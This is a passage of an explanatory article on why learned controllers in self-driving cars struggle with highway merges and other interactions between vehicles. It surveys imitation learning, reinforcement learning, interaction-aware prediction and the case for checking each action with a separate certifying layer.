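# Why learned vehicle controllers fail in merging and other multi-vehicle interactions, and the case for certifying their actions

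## What does a merge demand of an automated driver?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes, with a person supervising or with nobody at the wheel. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the software's rules by hand, but increasingly they train it on recordings of human driving and in simulated traffic. Software trained this way is called a learned controller, and it uses patterns in data to choose the vehicle's path, speed or steering. Learned controllers handle a great deal of everyday driving, but many researchers think they are least dependable where several vehicles react to one another. The usual example is the merge, which means moving into a lane that other vehicles already use, often before one's own lane ends.

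A merge is hard because the driver joining the lane needs space, and whether the space will be there depends on other drivers who may not have decided what to do yet.

### From the sensors to the steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules. Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to work out the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction software forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning software uses the forecast to choose a trajectory (a path with a speed at each point), and control software turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Much of the design's appeal is that engineers can debug or replace each module on its own.

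An end-to-end system replaces the chain of separate modules, or at least the hand-designed interfaces between them, with one neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so a bad steering command changes even the layers that detect other cars, and nobody has to decide in advance what prediction should pass to planning. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) describes those interfaces as the weak point of modular designs, because errors accumulate across them and the separate parts struggle to find a good overall solution when traffic is highly interactive. Removing the interfaces makes it harder for engineers to tell why the network did what it did. Many systems fall between the two designs. The survey calls networks "modular end-to-end" if they keep recognisable perception, prediction and planning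 stages but train them toward one shared objective.

A learned controller can be the planning module (usually called the planner) of a modular driving system, or the entire network of an end-to-end one. In a merge, either kind has to commit the car to a gap, a speed and a moment to steer.

### How a controller learns

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce recorded human driving. The network receives the scene and predicts how the human driver used the wheel and pedals, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and what the driver did. Passengers tend to find the result natural. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit imitation with comfortable speed control and with merging and yielding that fit what other drivers expect. But people are inconsistent, even with themselves, so a network often cannot match them closely, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) point out in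 *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Its small errors can add up over time to large ones.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step the controller, called a policy, receives a description of the situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For a merge, a designer might reward getting across and moving smoothly, and penalize crashes heavily. Because the errors include collisions, most of the practice happens in simulation. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach that starts with imitation, to get a competent baseline, and then applies reinforcement learning to rare and dangerous cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, object that safety typically enters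 such training only as terms in the reward and not as a hard constraint.

A simulator also needs something to drive the other cars. In self-play, copies of the same controller drive them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split their simulated cars into two groups and trained one while the other group's controller stayed fixed. When learning stabilized, they swapped the groups' roles, and they alternated this way for ten rounds.

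The same difficulty arises in testing. The easy way to test a controller is to replay recorded traffic and see what the controller would have done. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an account by Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the newcomer. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what happens next. If the car cuts in, the simulated driver behind it may or may not brake. Xu and colleagues report that the field is moving toward closed-loop benchmarks such as nuPlan and the driving simulator CARLA.

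The distinction matters for merges because a recorded car can't yield. Liu and colleagues built a merging controller around an explicit game-theoretic model of other drivers and tested it on recorded traffic from US Highway 101, where it completed 97.5% of merges safely. The recorded cars kept to their paths whatever the merging car did, so this result is good evidence that the controller can find room among drivers who ignore it. The evidence for drivers who respond comes from separate runs that Liu and colleagues did in simulated traffic.

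### Optional, forced and double merges

The least demanding case is an optional lane change, such as passing a slow truck. If the gap looks doubtful, the car can stay in its lane and lose a little time, so a controller that rarely makes optional lane changes is annoying at worst.

In a forced merge, such as at a highway on-ramp, the lane is ending and the car has to leave it. Liu and colleagues note that dense traffic may have no gap large enough, so the merging car has to get a driver in the target lane to make one. That driver may *proceed*, leaving the merging car to slot in behind, or *yield* and let it in ahead. The outcome depends partly on positions and speeds, which sensors can measure, and partly on the driver's style, personality and mood, which they can't. An overly cautious controller gives way to everyone, including drivers who were about to let it in, and eventually fails to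 merge. It may then have to join fast traffic from a standstill at the end of the ramp. An overly aggressive controller runs into drivers who were not going to yield.

The double merge is even harder. Two streams of traffic arrive from the left and the right, and some of the cars in each have to cross to the other side. A car that fails to cross in time ends up on the wrong side of the intersection, so drivers in both streams have a strong incentive to force their way across. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied, the merging area is 100 m long, and the cars start preparing 300 m before it. At 16 m/s this takes about 25 seconds, or roughly 250 decisions at ten a second, and the results of many of them appear only at the end. For each nearby car, the controller has to decide whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it.

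Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the job in two. A learned part chose the target speed, the position across the lanes and whom to give way to. A non-learned planner then looked for a trajectory that fitted those choices and met hard constraints, such as staying on the road and not coming close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. They used proprietary software and data, and they present the result as a demonstration that others could not reproduce. The design still matters because it keeps the safety rules outside the learned part.

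### One merge with three possible followers

For example, an automated car, which the research literature calls the ego vehicle, is on a ramp at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and has to join traffic moving at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). Accelerating at 2 m/s², it reaches 28 m/s in 4 seconds and covers 96 m, at an average of 24 m/s. Liu and colleagues allow 3 seconds for a lane change, so the ego vehicle spends most of those 4 seconds changing lanes.

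When the manoeuvre starts, a follower in the target lane is travelling at 28 m/s, with its front bumper 30 m behind the ego vehicle's rear bumper. The outcome depends on what the follower's driver does next.

| The follower | Distance covered in 4 s | Speed after 4 s | Gap after 4 s | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slows at 1 m/s² | 104 m | 24 m/s | 22 m | 0.9 s |
| holds its speed | 112 m | 28 m/s | 14 m | 0.5 s |
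| speeds up at 1 m/s² | 120 m | 32 m/s | 6 m | 0.2 s |

Headway here is the time the follower would need, at its present speed, to reach the position of the car ahead.

If the follower slows, the gap shrinks to about 19 m and then opens again, and the merge is uneventful. If it holds its speed, the two cars end up at the same speed but uncomfortably close, and the follower will probably ease off. If it speeds up, it is 6 m behind and still closing at 4 m/s, which leaves 1.5 seconds to contact. If its driver takes one of those seconds to react, 2 m remain, and avoiding a collision takes braking of at least 4 m/s².

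The ego vehicle did exactly the same thing each time. A comfortable merge and a near miss differ only in whether the following driver presses lightly on the accelerator, which is hard to detect early on. After one second, a follower that speeds up is half a metre ahead of where it would have been at constant speed. After two seconds the difference is 2 m, and by then the ego vehicle may well be partly in the lane.

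The merging car could still back out. The model that Liu and colleagues use lets it abandon a lane change at any time step and return to its own lane. It could also wait for better evidence before starting, but at 20 m/s every second of waiting uses up 20 m of ramp. A real follower also has many more options than the three in the table. Liu and colleagues consider 81 acceleration profiles for each car in the target lane and 162 trajectories for the merging car. That gives about 13,000 combinations with one follower and about 86 million with three, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had little hope for methods that enumerate everything all the cars might do.

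### Learned controllers on the road in 2026

Learned controllers already drive on public roads. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in its Full Self-Driving system with a single neural network that runs from the cameras to the steering and pedals. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. Its tasks include merging onto highways, while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists 1.28 million active subscriptions. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, an article for the Chinese news site Tencent, that the number had risen to 1.74 million by the third quarter, up 67% in a year. Rivian, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have announced plans for similar supervised systems.

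Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and cites unnamed sources for the plan in its title. Tesla's robotaxis have passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving.

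The two companies give different accounts of what keeps a learned controller safe. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and a separate layer in the car that verifies them. Waymo later added that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It also calls the layer "AI-based", so the verification may not be a proof. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has an interest in that being true, since a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up.

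Tesla relies mainly on an attentive driver, software that monitors the driver's attention, and fleet statistics. It argues that the way its network chooses a trajectory does not fit regulations written as deterministic rules. It also concedes that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for how often the cars encounter merges in heavy traffic. Its totals may well show that the system is safe on average, but they can't show whether it is less safe in merges.

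### The claim to test

The thesis is that learned controllers are unreliable where vehicles react to one another, so a separate program, a checker, should check each action before the car carries it out. The checker would accept an action only with a certificate, meaning evidence that the action is safe under stated assumptions. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) make roughly this case in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They argue that training penalties reduce collisions but don't rule them out, so the safeguard must not depend on how well the controller copes with new situations. Their vehicles cooperate and broadcast their positions and routes to each other, which makes the problem considerably easier than merging with unfamiliar vehicles that may do neither.

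Even if learned controllers are unreliable in merges, checking their actions may not be the remedy. Training may improve until controllers make almost no errors for a checker to catch, and Nebot and Berrio Perez think reinforcement learning on rare cases could produce driving safer than a human's. A checker also has no more information than the controller about what the follower will do. If it assumes the follower will speed up, it rejects a merge that would have worked with either of the other two drivers in the table. If it assumes the follower will hold its speed, it may approve a merge that ends 6 m in front of a car that is still closing.

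## Why does training leave rare collisions in place?

The usual training methods have weaknesses that more of the same training may not fix. Reinforcement learning gets very little information about accidents that almost never happen. Imitation learning trains a controller on situations human drivers got into, which differ from the ones the controller gets into when it drives. The controller can also learn to respond to something other than what the human was responding to.

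### The price of a rare accident

Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that this is a poor way to prevent rare events. Suppose a completed merge earns a reward of 1 and an abandoned one earns −1. Compared with a cautious controller, a more aggressive one completes one extra merge in every hundred attempts and causes one extra accident in every million. The extra merges raise its average reward by 0.02. If the penalty for an accident is 1,000, the extra accidents lower that average by only 0.001, so training favours the aggressive controller. The penalty has to exceed 20,000 before training favours the cautious one.

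More generally, suppose an accident has probability *p* and reward −*r*, and every other attempt earns between −1 and 1. Accidents then lower the average reward by *pr*. To outweigh whatever the controller might gain by taking risks, *pr* has to be well above 1, so *r* has to be far larger than 1/*p*. If one attempt in a billion ends in an accident (*p* = 10⁻⁹), a penalty of *r* = 10¹⁰ would be enough, since *pr* is then 10.

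The trouble is what this penalty does to the variance, which measures how widely the reward scatters around its average. The variance of the reward *R* is the average of *R*² minus the square of the average of *R*. Accidents alone contribute *pr*² to the first term. The average of *R* can't be further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*), so

Var(*R*) ≥ *pr*² − (*pr* + 1 − *p*)².

With the numbers above, *pr*² is 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, and the subtracted term is about 121. The variance is therefore close to 10¹¹ and the standard deviation is about 316,000, even though the quantity nearly always lies between −1 and 1.

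Policy gradient, the training method that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse, runs a batch of attempts and makes the actions in each one more or less likely in proportion to its total reward. The chance of even one accident in a batch of a million merges is about one in a thousand, so nearly every batch contains no accidents to learn from. When a batch does contain an accident, that single attempt outweighs all the others by a factor of ten billion, and training pushes the controller sharply away from whatever it happened to do in that attempt.

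Averaging over more attempts reduces the error, but slowly. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 1, which is still as large as the reward for a completed merge, training needs about 10¹¹ attempts. At 25 seconds each, that is roughly 79,000 years of driving. The first accident alone takes a billion attempts on average, or about 800 years. A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, a running estimate of the normal reward, from each result, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline has to come from the same data and has the same variance.

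The argument's weak point is its assumption that a controller learns about accidents only by having them. Near misses are much more common than collisions, and a designer can penalize them. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a large collision penalty with a reward that scores the situation at every step, and it reports that the controller learns safe driving even with the collision penalty set to zero. That is a good reply to the claim that the penalty has to be enormous, but safety then depends on the step-by-step reward, which has to score danger correctly in situations its designers may not have thought of. And no test of ordinary length could distinguish an accident rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

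### The 2016 remedy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learning process, so their double-merge controller combines a network that learns to make choices with a planner that is not learned. Because the planner rejects dangerous trajectories regardless of the network's choices, the reward no longer has to deter accidents, and the network can learn from rewards of ordinary size for comfort and progress.

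The learned part gives each nearby car a label, and the planner turns the labels into penalties. If the label is "give way", the planner penalizes any trajectory that reaches the point where the two paths cross less than half a second after the other car. If the label is "take way", it penalizes any trajectory that doesn't get the ego vehicle there at least half a second before the other car. The planner then plans the next second in ten steps, searching for the trajectory that has the lowest total penalty and meets the hard constraints.

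The learned part is a chain of small decisions, which the paper calls an options graph. The controller first decides whether it is already in the merging area, then whether to change lanes, and then whether to go, stay or "push", which means driving on the lane line to claim space. It then picks a speed and labels the other cars one by one. Splitting up the decisions helps reduce a separate source of variance, the length of the task. For example, once the controller has decided to go, its labels can be evaluated over two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps, instead of the roughly 250 steps in the whole manoeuvre.

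There is little evidence that this works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the network by imitation before self-play began and published videos of the result. Others could not reproduce the demonstration, and it included no comparison with other methods.

They also say that the design always ensures functional safety, which seems too strong. The planner keeps the car away from the *predicted* positions of other cars, so a following car that moves differently can still hit it. The one-second planning horizon is also short. At 16 m/s, a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, so a one-second trajectory can be free of collisions and still leave the car with no safe way to continue.

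### Small errors that compound

Imitation learning avoids the variance problem because it has no accident penalty to estimate. But the controller's actions affect its later camera images. If it steers slightly wide, the next image shows a view that rarely appears in recordings of careful human drivers, so its next decision is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much mistakes can compound. Suppose a controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured on situations the human driver reached, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Over a task of *T* steps, the controller's total penalty can exceed the human's by as much as *T*²ε. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the difference would be at most *T*ε.

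*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the expected number of errors for a controller that cannot recover from its first mistake. If the controller has probability ε of making that mistake at each step, the mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). The controller then errs at all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* to the end of a run of *T* steps. Multiplying this number by its probability and summing over *t* gives a total that grows with the square of *T*.

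For the 250 steps of the double merge, with ε = 10⁻⁶, *T*²ε is 0.0625 and *T*ε is 0.00025. The chance of at least one mistake is about one in 4,000, whether or not the controller can recover. A mistake leads to one bad step if the controller recovers immediately and about 125 on average if it never recovers. Without recovery, the expected number of bad steps is therefore about 0.03, half the *T*²ε bound. That bound describes the worst case, and a competent controller on a straight road does much better. For continuous actions such as steering, though, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs cases in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

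*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert drives first, and the controller trains on the recording. The controller then drives, and the expert marks the right action for each situation the controller reached. The controller retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats for several rounds, so the controller learns what to do after its own mistakes.

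Under some technical conditions, DAgger reduces the extra cost to about *uT*ε, where ε now measures mistakes in the situations the controller itself reaches. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If no recovery is possible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. An expert can quickly correct a drift within a lane, but cannot recover after the controller pulls out in front of a fast follower with no room to brake. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the errors that make merging dangerous.

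In an early test, Ross and colleagues taught a program to steer in a kart-racing game. Training it on more laps by the human player did not reduce how often it fell off the track, because the laps were much alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

Compounding error remains a practical problem. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested leading end-to-end models on ordinary turns at junctions in photorealistic closed-loop simulators. Six published models passed 36% of the turns on average. One of them planned a path more than slightly off the human's on 2–3% of frames when it started from recorded positions, and on 12% when it started from positions it had reached itself. Rotating the car by 4° toward the model's vulnerable side as it entered the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had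 been passing.

Gao and colleagues then trained a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Training on recordings raised its pass rate on one benchmark from 19% to 51%, and a DAgger stage, which added examples from the controller's own driving, raised it to 76%. That stage also added a rule-based speed layer, but removing the layer left performance on turns about the same. Removing the examples from the controller's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

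An older and easier method is to show the controller artificial mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) recounts that Nvidia trained PilotNet on shifted and rotated camera views so that it would learn to return to its lane. Gao and colleagues similarly pushed a simulated car off its line. The controller learned to correct for the pushes, completing 23 of 27 turns in which it was pushed, compared with 14 for a control, but it got no better at undisturbed turns. Its own errors seem to differ from the ones engineers think to inject. Collisions with other vehicles caused only about a tenth of the failed turns, so these results mostly concern steering and provide little evidence about negotiation between vehicles.

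*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that is more informative about other cars, used the same approach on 433 simulated scenes. DAgger cut the number of scenes with a score of zero from 91 to 35, mainly by keeping the car on the road and on its route, but the number of at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. This is unsurprising, because the corrections taught steering and never told the controller to slow down, so the experiment doesn't show whether DAgger could teach braking. A hand-written rule kept front collisions down by limiting speed according to the network's estimate of the car ahead. Without the rule, front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. This is some support for limiting a learned controller with a rule that isn't learned, though the other cars in these scenes replayed recordings and could not react.

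### Copying the wrong cue

Compounding error may not fully explain why imitation fails. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) discusses controllers that choose each action from a delayed view of the situation. Because they make a new decision at every step, their errors should compound as usual, yet they do well on human demonstrations. The delay seems to help them capture how a human's action depends on what came before.

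Information about the past can also mislead a controller. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and still have a low training error. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to use another cue, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better despite having less information.

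Researchers call this causal confusion. The controller relies on something that accompanies the human's action but doesn't cause it. The pedestrian causes the braking and, a moment later, the light. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls the problem "latching", because the controller latches on to its own recent behaviour.

Speed and past movement can mislead a controller in the same way as the light. De Haan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which researchers trained two versions of a controller in a realistic video game. The version that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other version, with a wide spread in both figures. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous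 Driving*, found that controllers which knew their own speed had trouble starting again after a stop. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary for the next moment, so the controllers learned to remain stopped once they had stopped. On a ramp, such a controller could stop to wait for a gap and then fail to move when one opens.

Human drivers who start changing lanes nearly always finish, so sideways movement in a recording predicts more sideways movement. A controller that learned this rule would do very well on recorded merges, but it would also keep moving across when the car behind it in the new lane accelerated, which could cause a collision.

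Good benchmark scores don't rule out such shortcuts. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that set a record for learned planners on a common CARLA benchmark, then changed the scenes to see what it was responding to. The planner had learned to steer around roadworks by reacting to the traffic cones, wherever they stood. It still swerved when the roadworks were in the opposite lane, and it didn't react at all when the cones were removed but the warning sign was left in place.

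The same planner had memorized the shape of a lane change. It did well at moderate distances from an obstacle, but when the car started closer, it failed to steer more sharply and planned a path into the obstacle. The rule-based driver that supplied its training data always changed lanes in much the same way. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that training needs more varied data, which is reasonable, since the planner could not have learned from these recordings that distance mattered. But adding more recordings does not necessarily add variety. Codevilla and colleagues had already found that extra recordings could make a controller worse in new surroundings, because most of them showed the same routine driving.

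One remedy, from De Haan and colleagues, is to train one network to drive with many different subsets of its inputs, then use expert answers or trial drives to find which subset works. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a driving system that randomly hides the car's past motion during training so that the network can't depend on it. DAgger also helps, because an expert will mark "brake" in situations where the light is off.

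No general fix has been found. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), who encountered the problem in robot arms, observe in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that each case has needed its own fix or a lot of expensive expert time, and that no fix has been shown to work in another case. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that reweighting or widening the set of training situations does not correct the confused relation. For example, if a human braked for a cyclist whom the car's sensors missed, training the network on more streets will not add the missing cyclist to that recording.

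### What newer training methods ease

The most direct answer to the variance argument is to stage accidents in simulation. Suppose a simulator sets up dangerous merges so often that accidents happen once in a thousand attempts, not once in a billion. Training can correct for the higher frequency by dividing each accident's penalty by a million, which reduces it to 10⁴. Accidents then contribute 10⁻³ × 10⁸ = 10⁵ to the variance, a million times less than before. To make this correction, designers need to know how much they have exaggerated the danger. Without it, the controller trains as if reckless followers were common and will probably hesitate at good gaps.

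Recent work tries to choose carefully which dangers to stage in training. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a controller against an adversary with a limited budget of disturbances, which encourages the adversary to use them only at the few moments that matter. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters the objects that most affect the controller's decisions, and reports that this teaches safety better than random changes. The study used about 4 million km of simulated driving. At 400 m per double merge, that is 10 million attempts, a hundredth of the number needed, on average, to see one accident that has a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt.

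Its strong safety results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores each plan separately and never exposes the controller to the consequences of its own plan. Gao and colleagues found that models that succeeded on 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM succeeded on 9–68% in closed-loop simulators. Targeted sampling makes rare events easier to learn from, but the NAVSIM results don't measure how well the controller copes after its own mistakes.

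Reinforcement learning after imitation mainly reduces compounding error, because the controller practises in the situations it creates. It should also reduce causal confusion, because a controller that waits for the brake light will crash in simulation and lose reward, however well it matched the recordings. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses a reward based on the car's distance from the human's recorded trajectory, so the controller gets feedback at every step, not only when something goes wrong.

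This reward is less helpful once other cars react. If the ego vehicle reaches a gap two seconds later than the human did, the recording no longer matches the surrounding traffic, and staying close to the human's path may be wrong. Learning by trial and error can also be hard to start. In a simulated test with a pedestrian hidden from view, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that unguided exploration often led straight to a collision, and it first relied on human corrections to bring the controller to a reasonable standard. The controller still has to encounter rare accidents, or good substitutes for them, before it can learn to avoid them.

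Very large simulations address that need by generating enormous amounts of driving, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) is one recent effort to apply self-play on this scale. At normal speed, 10,000 simulated cars would complete the 800 years of merging needed to see a one-in-a-billion accident in about a month. They would complete the 79,000 years needed for a rough estimate of the average reward in about eight years, and simulators can run faster than normal speed. The variance argument is therefore better read as a claim that learning takes a great deal of simulation, which is becoming less expensive, than as a proof that learning can't work. However, a simulator can produce only the accidents that its simulated drivers can cause. If none of them ever speeds up to close a gap, a billion merges will contain no examples of that behavior.

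## Why are other drivers' reactions hard to learn?

A simulated driver who never closes a gap is one example of a wider problem. A controller can't learn what the driver behind will do as a fixed property, the way it can learn braking distance, because that driver's behavior depends partly on what the ego vehicle does. The controller has to learn how people will respond to its own moves, but recordings of human driving show only how people responded to each other.

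### Forecast first, plan second

In a modular system, prediction comes before planning. The system forecasts where other cars will be, and the planner treats those places as occupied at the forecast times. It then searches for the best path through the remaining space, carries out the first part of it, and starts again a fraction of a second later with new sensor data. Because each forecast is finished before the planner considers any plan, the forecast can't depend on which plan the planner picks.

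Suppose dense traffic is moving at 10 m/s with 12 m between cars. The ego vehicle is 5 m long and its planner requires 5 m clear at each end, so it needs a 15 m gap. In the forecast, every car holds its speed and every gap is still 12 m after three seconds, so the planner rejects them all. It waits, forecasts again and gets the same result until the vehicle reaches the end of the ramp. A human driver would signal and edge over, and another driver would probably slow down. Driving 1 m/s slower for three seconds would add 3 m to the gap, giving the ego vehicle the 15 m it needs.

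Uncertainty about the cars' speeds makes the problem worse. If each car might be travelling 1 m/s faster or slower than measured, then after three seconds the car in front could be 3 m further back than forecast and the car behind 3 m further forward, leaving a guaranteed gap of only 6 m.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this failure, now known as the "freezing robot" problem, in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

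Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts of where people will walk would not be enough for a robot to navigate a dense crowd well. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everybody is going to walk. It scores each of its possible paths by length, plus penalties for collisions, so its best score depends only on the space other people leave free. Each extra person in a room of fixed size takes up more of that space, so in a dense enough crowd even the best path scores badly. A less certain forecast makes this worse because it marks more of the room as possibly occupied. People walking shoulder to shoulder would let the robot through if it approached, but a planner that takes their paths as given will go all the way round them.

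Trautman's remedy was to treat the robot as a member of the crowd. The method starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. For every pair, it then multiplies the probability of a combination of paths by a factor such as

1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how close is too close, and α is just below 1. The factor is near 1 when they are far apart and near 0 when they almost touch. Combinations in which people collide become very unlikely, and those in which everyone gives way a little become more likely. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination.

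Trautman tested this in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy periods, with 488 runs across all the methods. The fullest version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way. So an overcautious robot isn't necessarily safe. But relying on cooperation is much riskier in a merge, because a driver at highway speed can't stop within a step as a pedestrian can.

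### Forecasts that depend on the plan

The equivalent idea for cars is ego-conditioned prediction, which makes a separate forecast for each plan the ego vehicle might follow. If the ego vehicle edges left, the forecast may show the car behind slowing down, and if it stays in its lane, the forecast may show that car holding its speed. The planner compares the plans along with the forecast reactions, so it can find a gap that doesn't exist yet but should open if the ego vehicle edges left.

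Game-theoretic planning works out the reaction from what the other driver seems to want. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour, to estimate what human drivers value. Their car then chose its actions *u*<sub>R</sub> to maximize

*R*<sub>R</sub>(*x*, *u*<sub>R</sub>, *u*<sub>H</sub>\*(*x*, *u*<sub>R</sub>)),

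where *x* is the current situation, *R*<sub>R</sub> is the car's own reward and *u*<sub>H</sub>\* is the response that would earn the human driver the most reward. Nobody programmed the car to be pushy, but it learned that it could merge in front of a person and make them slow down. When Sadigh and colleagues had it treat the person as a moving obstacle instead, it merged behind. A user study suggested that the car could get real people to react as it intended.

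These games are slow to solve because each side's best move depends on the other's. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) avoided some of this delay in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* by solving a strategic game over a long horizon and using the result to guide a detailed short-horizon planner.

If the forecast depends on the plan, the car can make the opposite error and count on a driver to yield who doesn't. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that this kind of planner is built on the assumption that the ego vehicle acts and everyone else reacts. Since drivers generally avoid crashes, the forecast tends to show them making room, so an aggressive plan can look safe. Trautman had rejected the same assumption for robots in crowds, arguing that it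 would make a robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

Recorded driving probably makes this mistake more likely. People mostly pull in front of drivers who have already slowed or left room, so in recorded merges the driver behind nearly always yields. A network trained on those merges can learn that pulling in makes the driver yield, even though the driver often yielded first, just as it can mistake the brake light for the cause of braking.

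### What the other driver intends

If half of drivers speed up when a car tries to merge and half slow down, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is that the driver will hold a steady speed, which no driver does. A useful forecast therefore must include several distinct futures and a probability for each.

To estimate the probabilities, a planner can treat the driver's intention as a hidden variable and update its estimate as it observes the driver. Liu and colleagues do this with two types of driver. A driver who means to yield assumes the merging car might do anything, and picks the action with the best worst case. A driver who means to proceed assumes the merging car will yield, and acts accordingly. The controller predicts what each type would do next, compares both predictions with what the driver did, and raises the probability of the type that fits better.

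For example, suppose yielding drivers brake at 1 m/s² on average, proceeding drivers accelerate at 1 m/s² on average, and individual readings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A controller that starts with even odds and measures braking of 1 m/s² should put the odds of yielding at about 7 to 1. A second independent reading of the same size raises the odds to about 55 to 1.

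That is fast, but it only works once the driver has something to react to. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) simulates cautious and aggressive drivers who follow the same rule until the ego vehicle comes within a set distance. Before that, each observation is equally likely from either type, so the odds stay even no matter how long the ego vehicle watches. Real drivers can also change their minds, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that a driver's intention stays the same throughout the merge. For example, a driver who was about to yield may lose patience if the merging car hesitates.

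The number of possible outcomes also multiplies with every extra car, as in the merge with three followers, which had 86 million combinations. In a double merge the order of passing matters too, and two streams of five cars can interleave in 252 ways. Liu and colleagues note that the time needed to solve one game among all the cars could grow exponentially with the number of cars, so their controller treats the ego vehicle and each other car as a separate pair. It caps the total risk across all pairs at a chosen limit, which keeps the chance of at least one unsafe outcome at or below that limit if the forecasts are right.

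But the forecast for each pair of vehicles leaves out the rest of the traffic. A driver who would otherwise let the ego vehicle in may not brake if a truck is close behind. A network could learn such effects from examples, but Liu and colleagues cite reports that public traffic datasets contain too few interactions among several vehicles.

### Learning while the others learn

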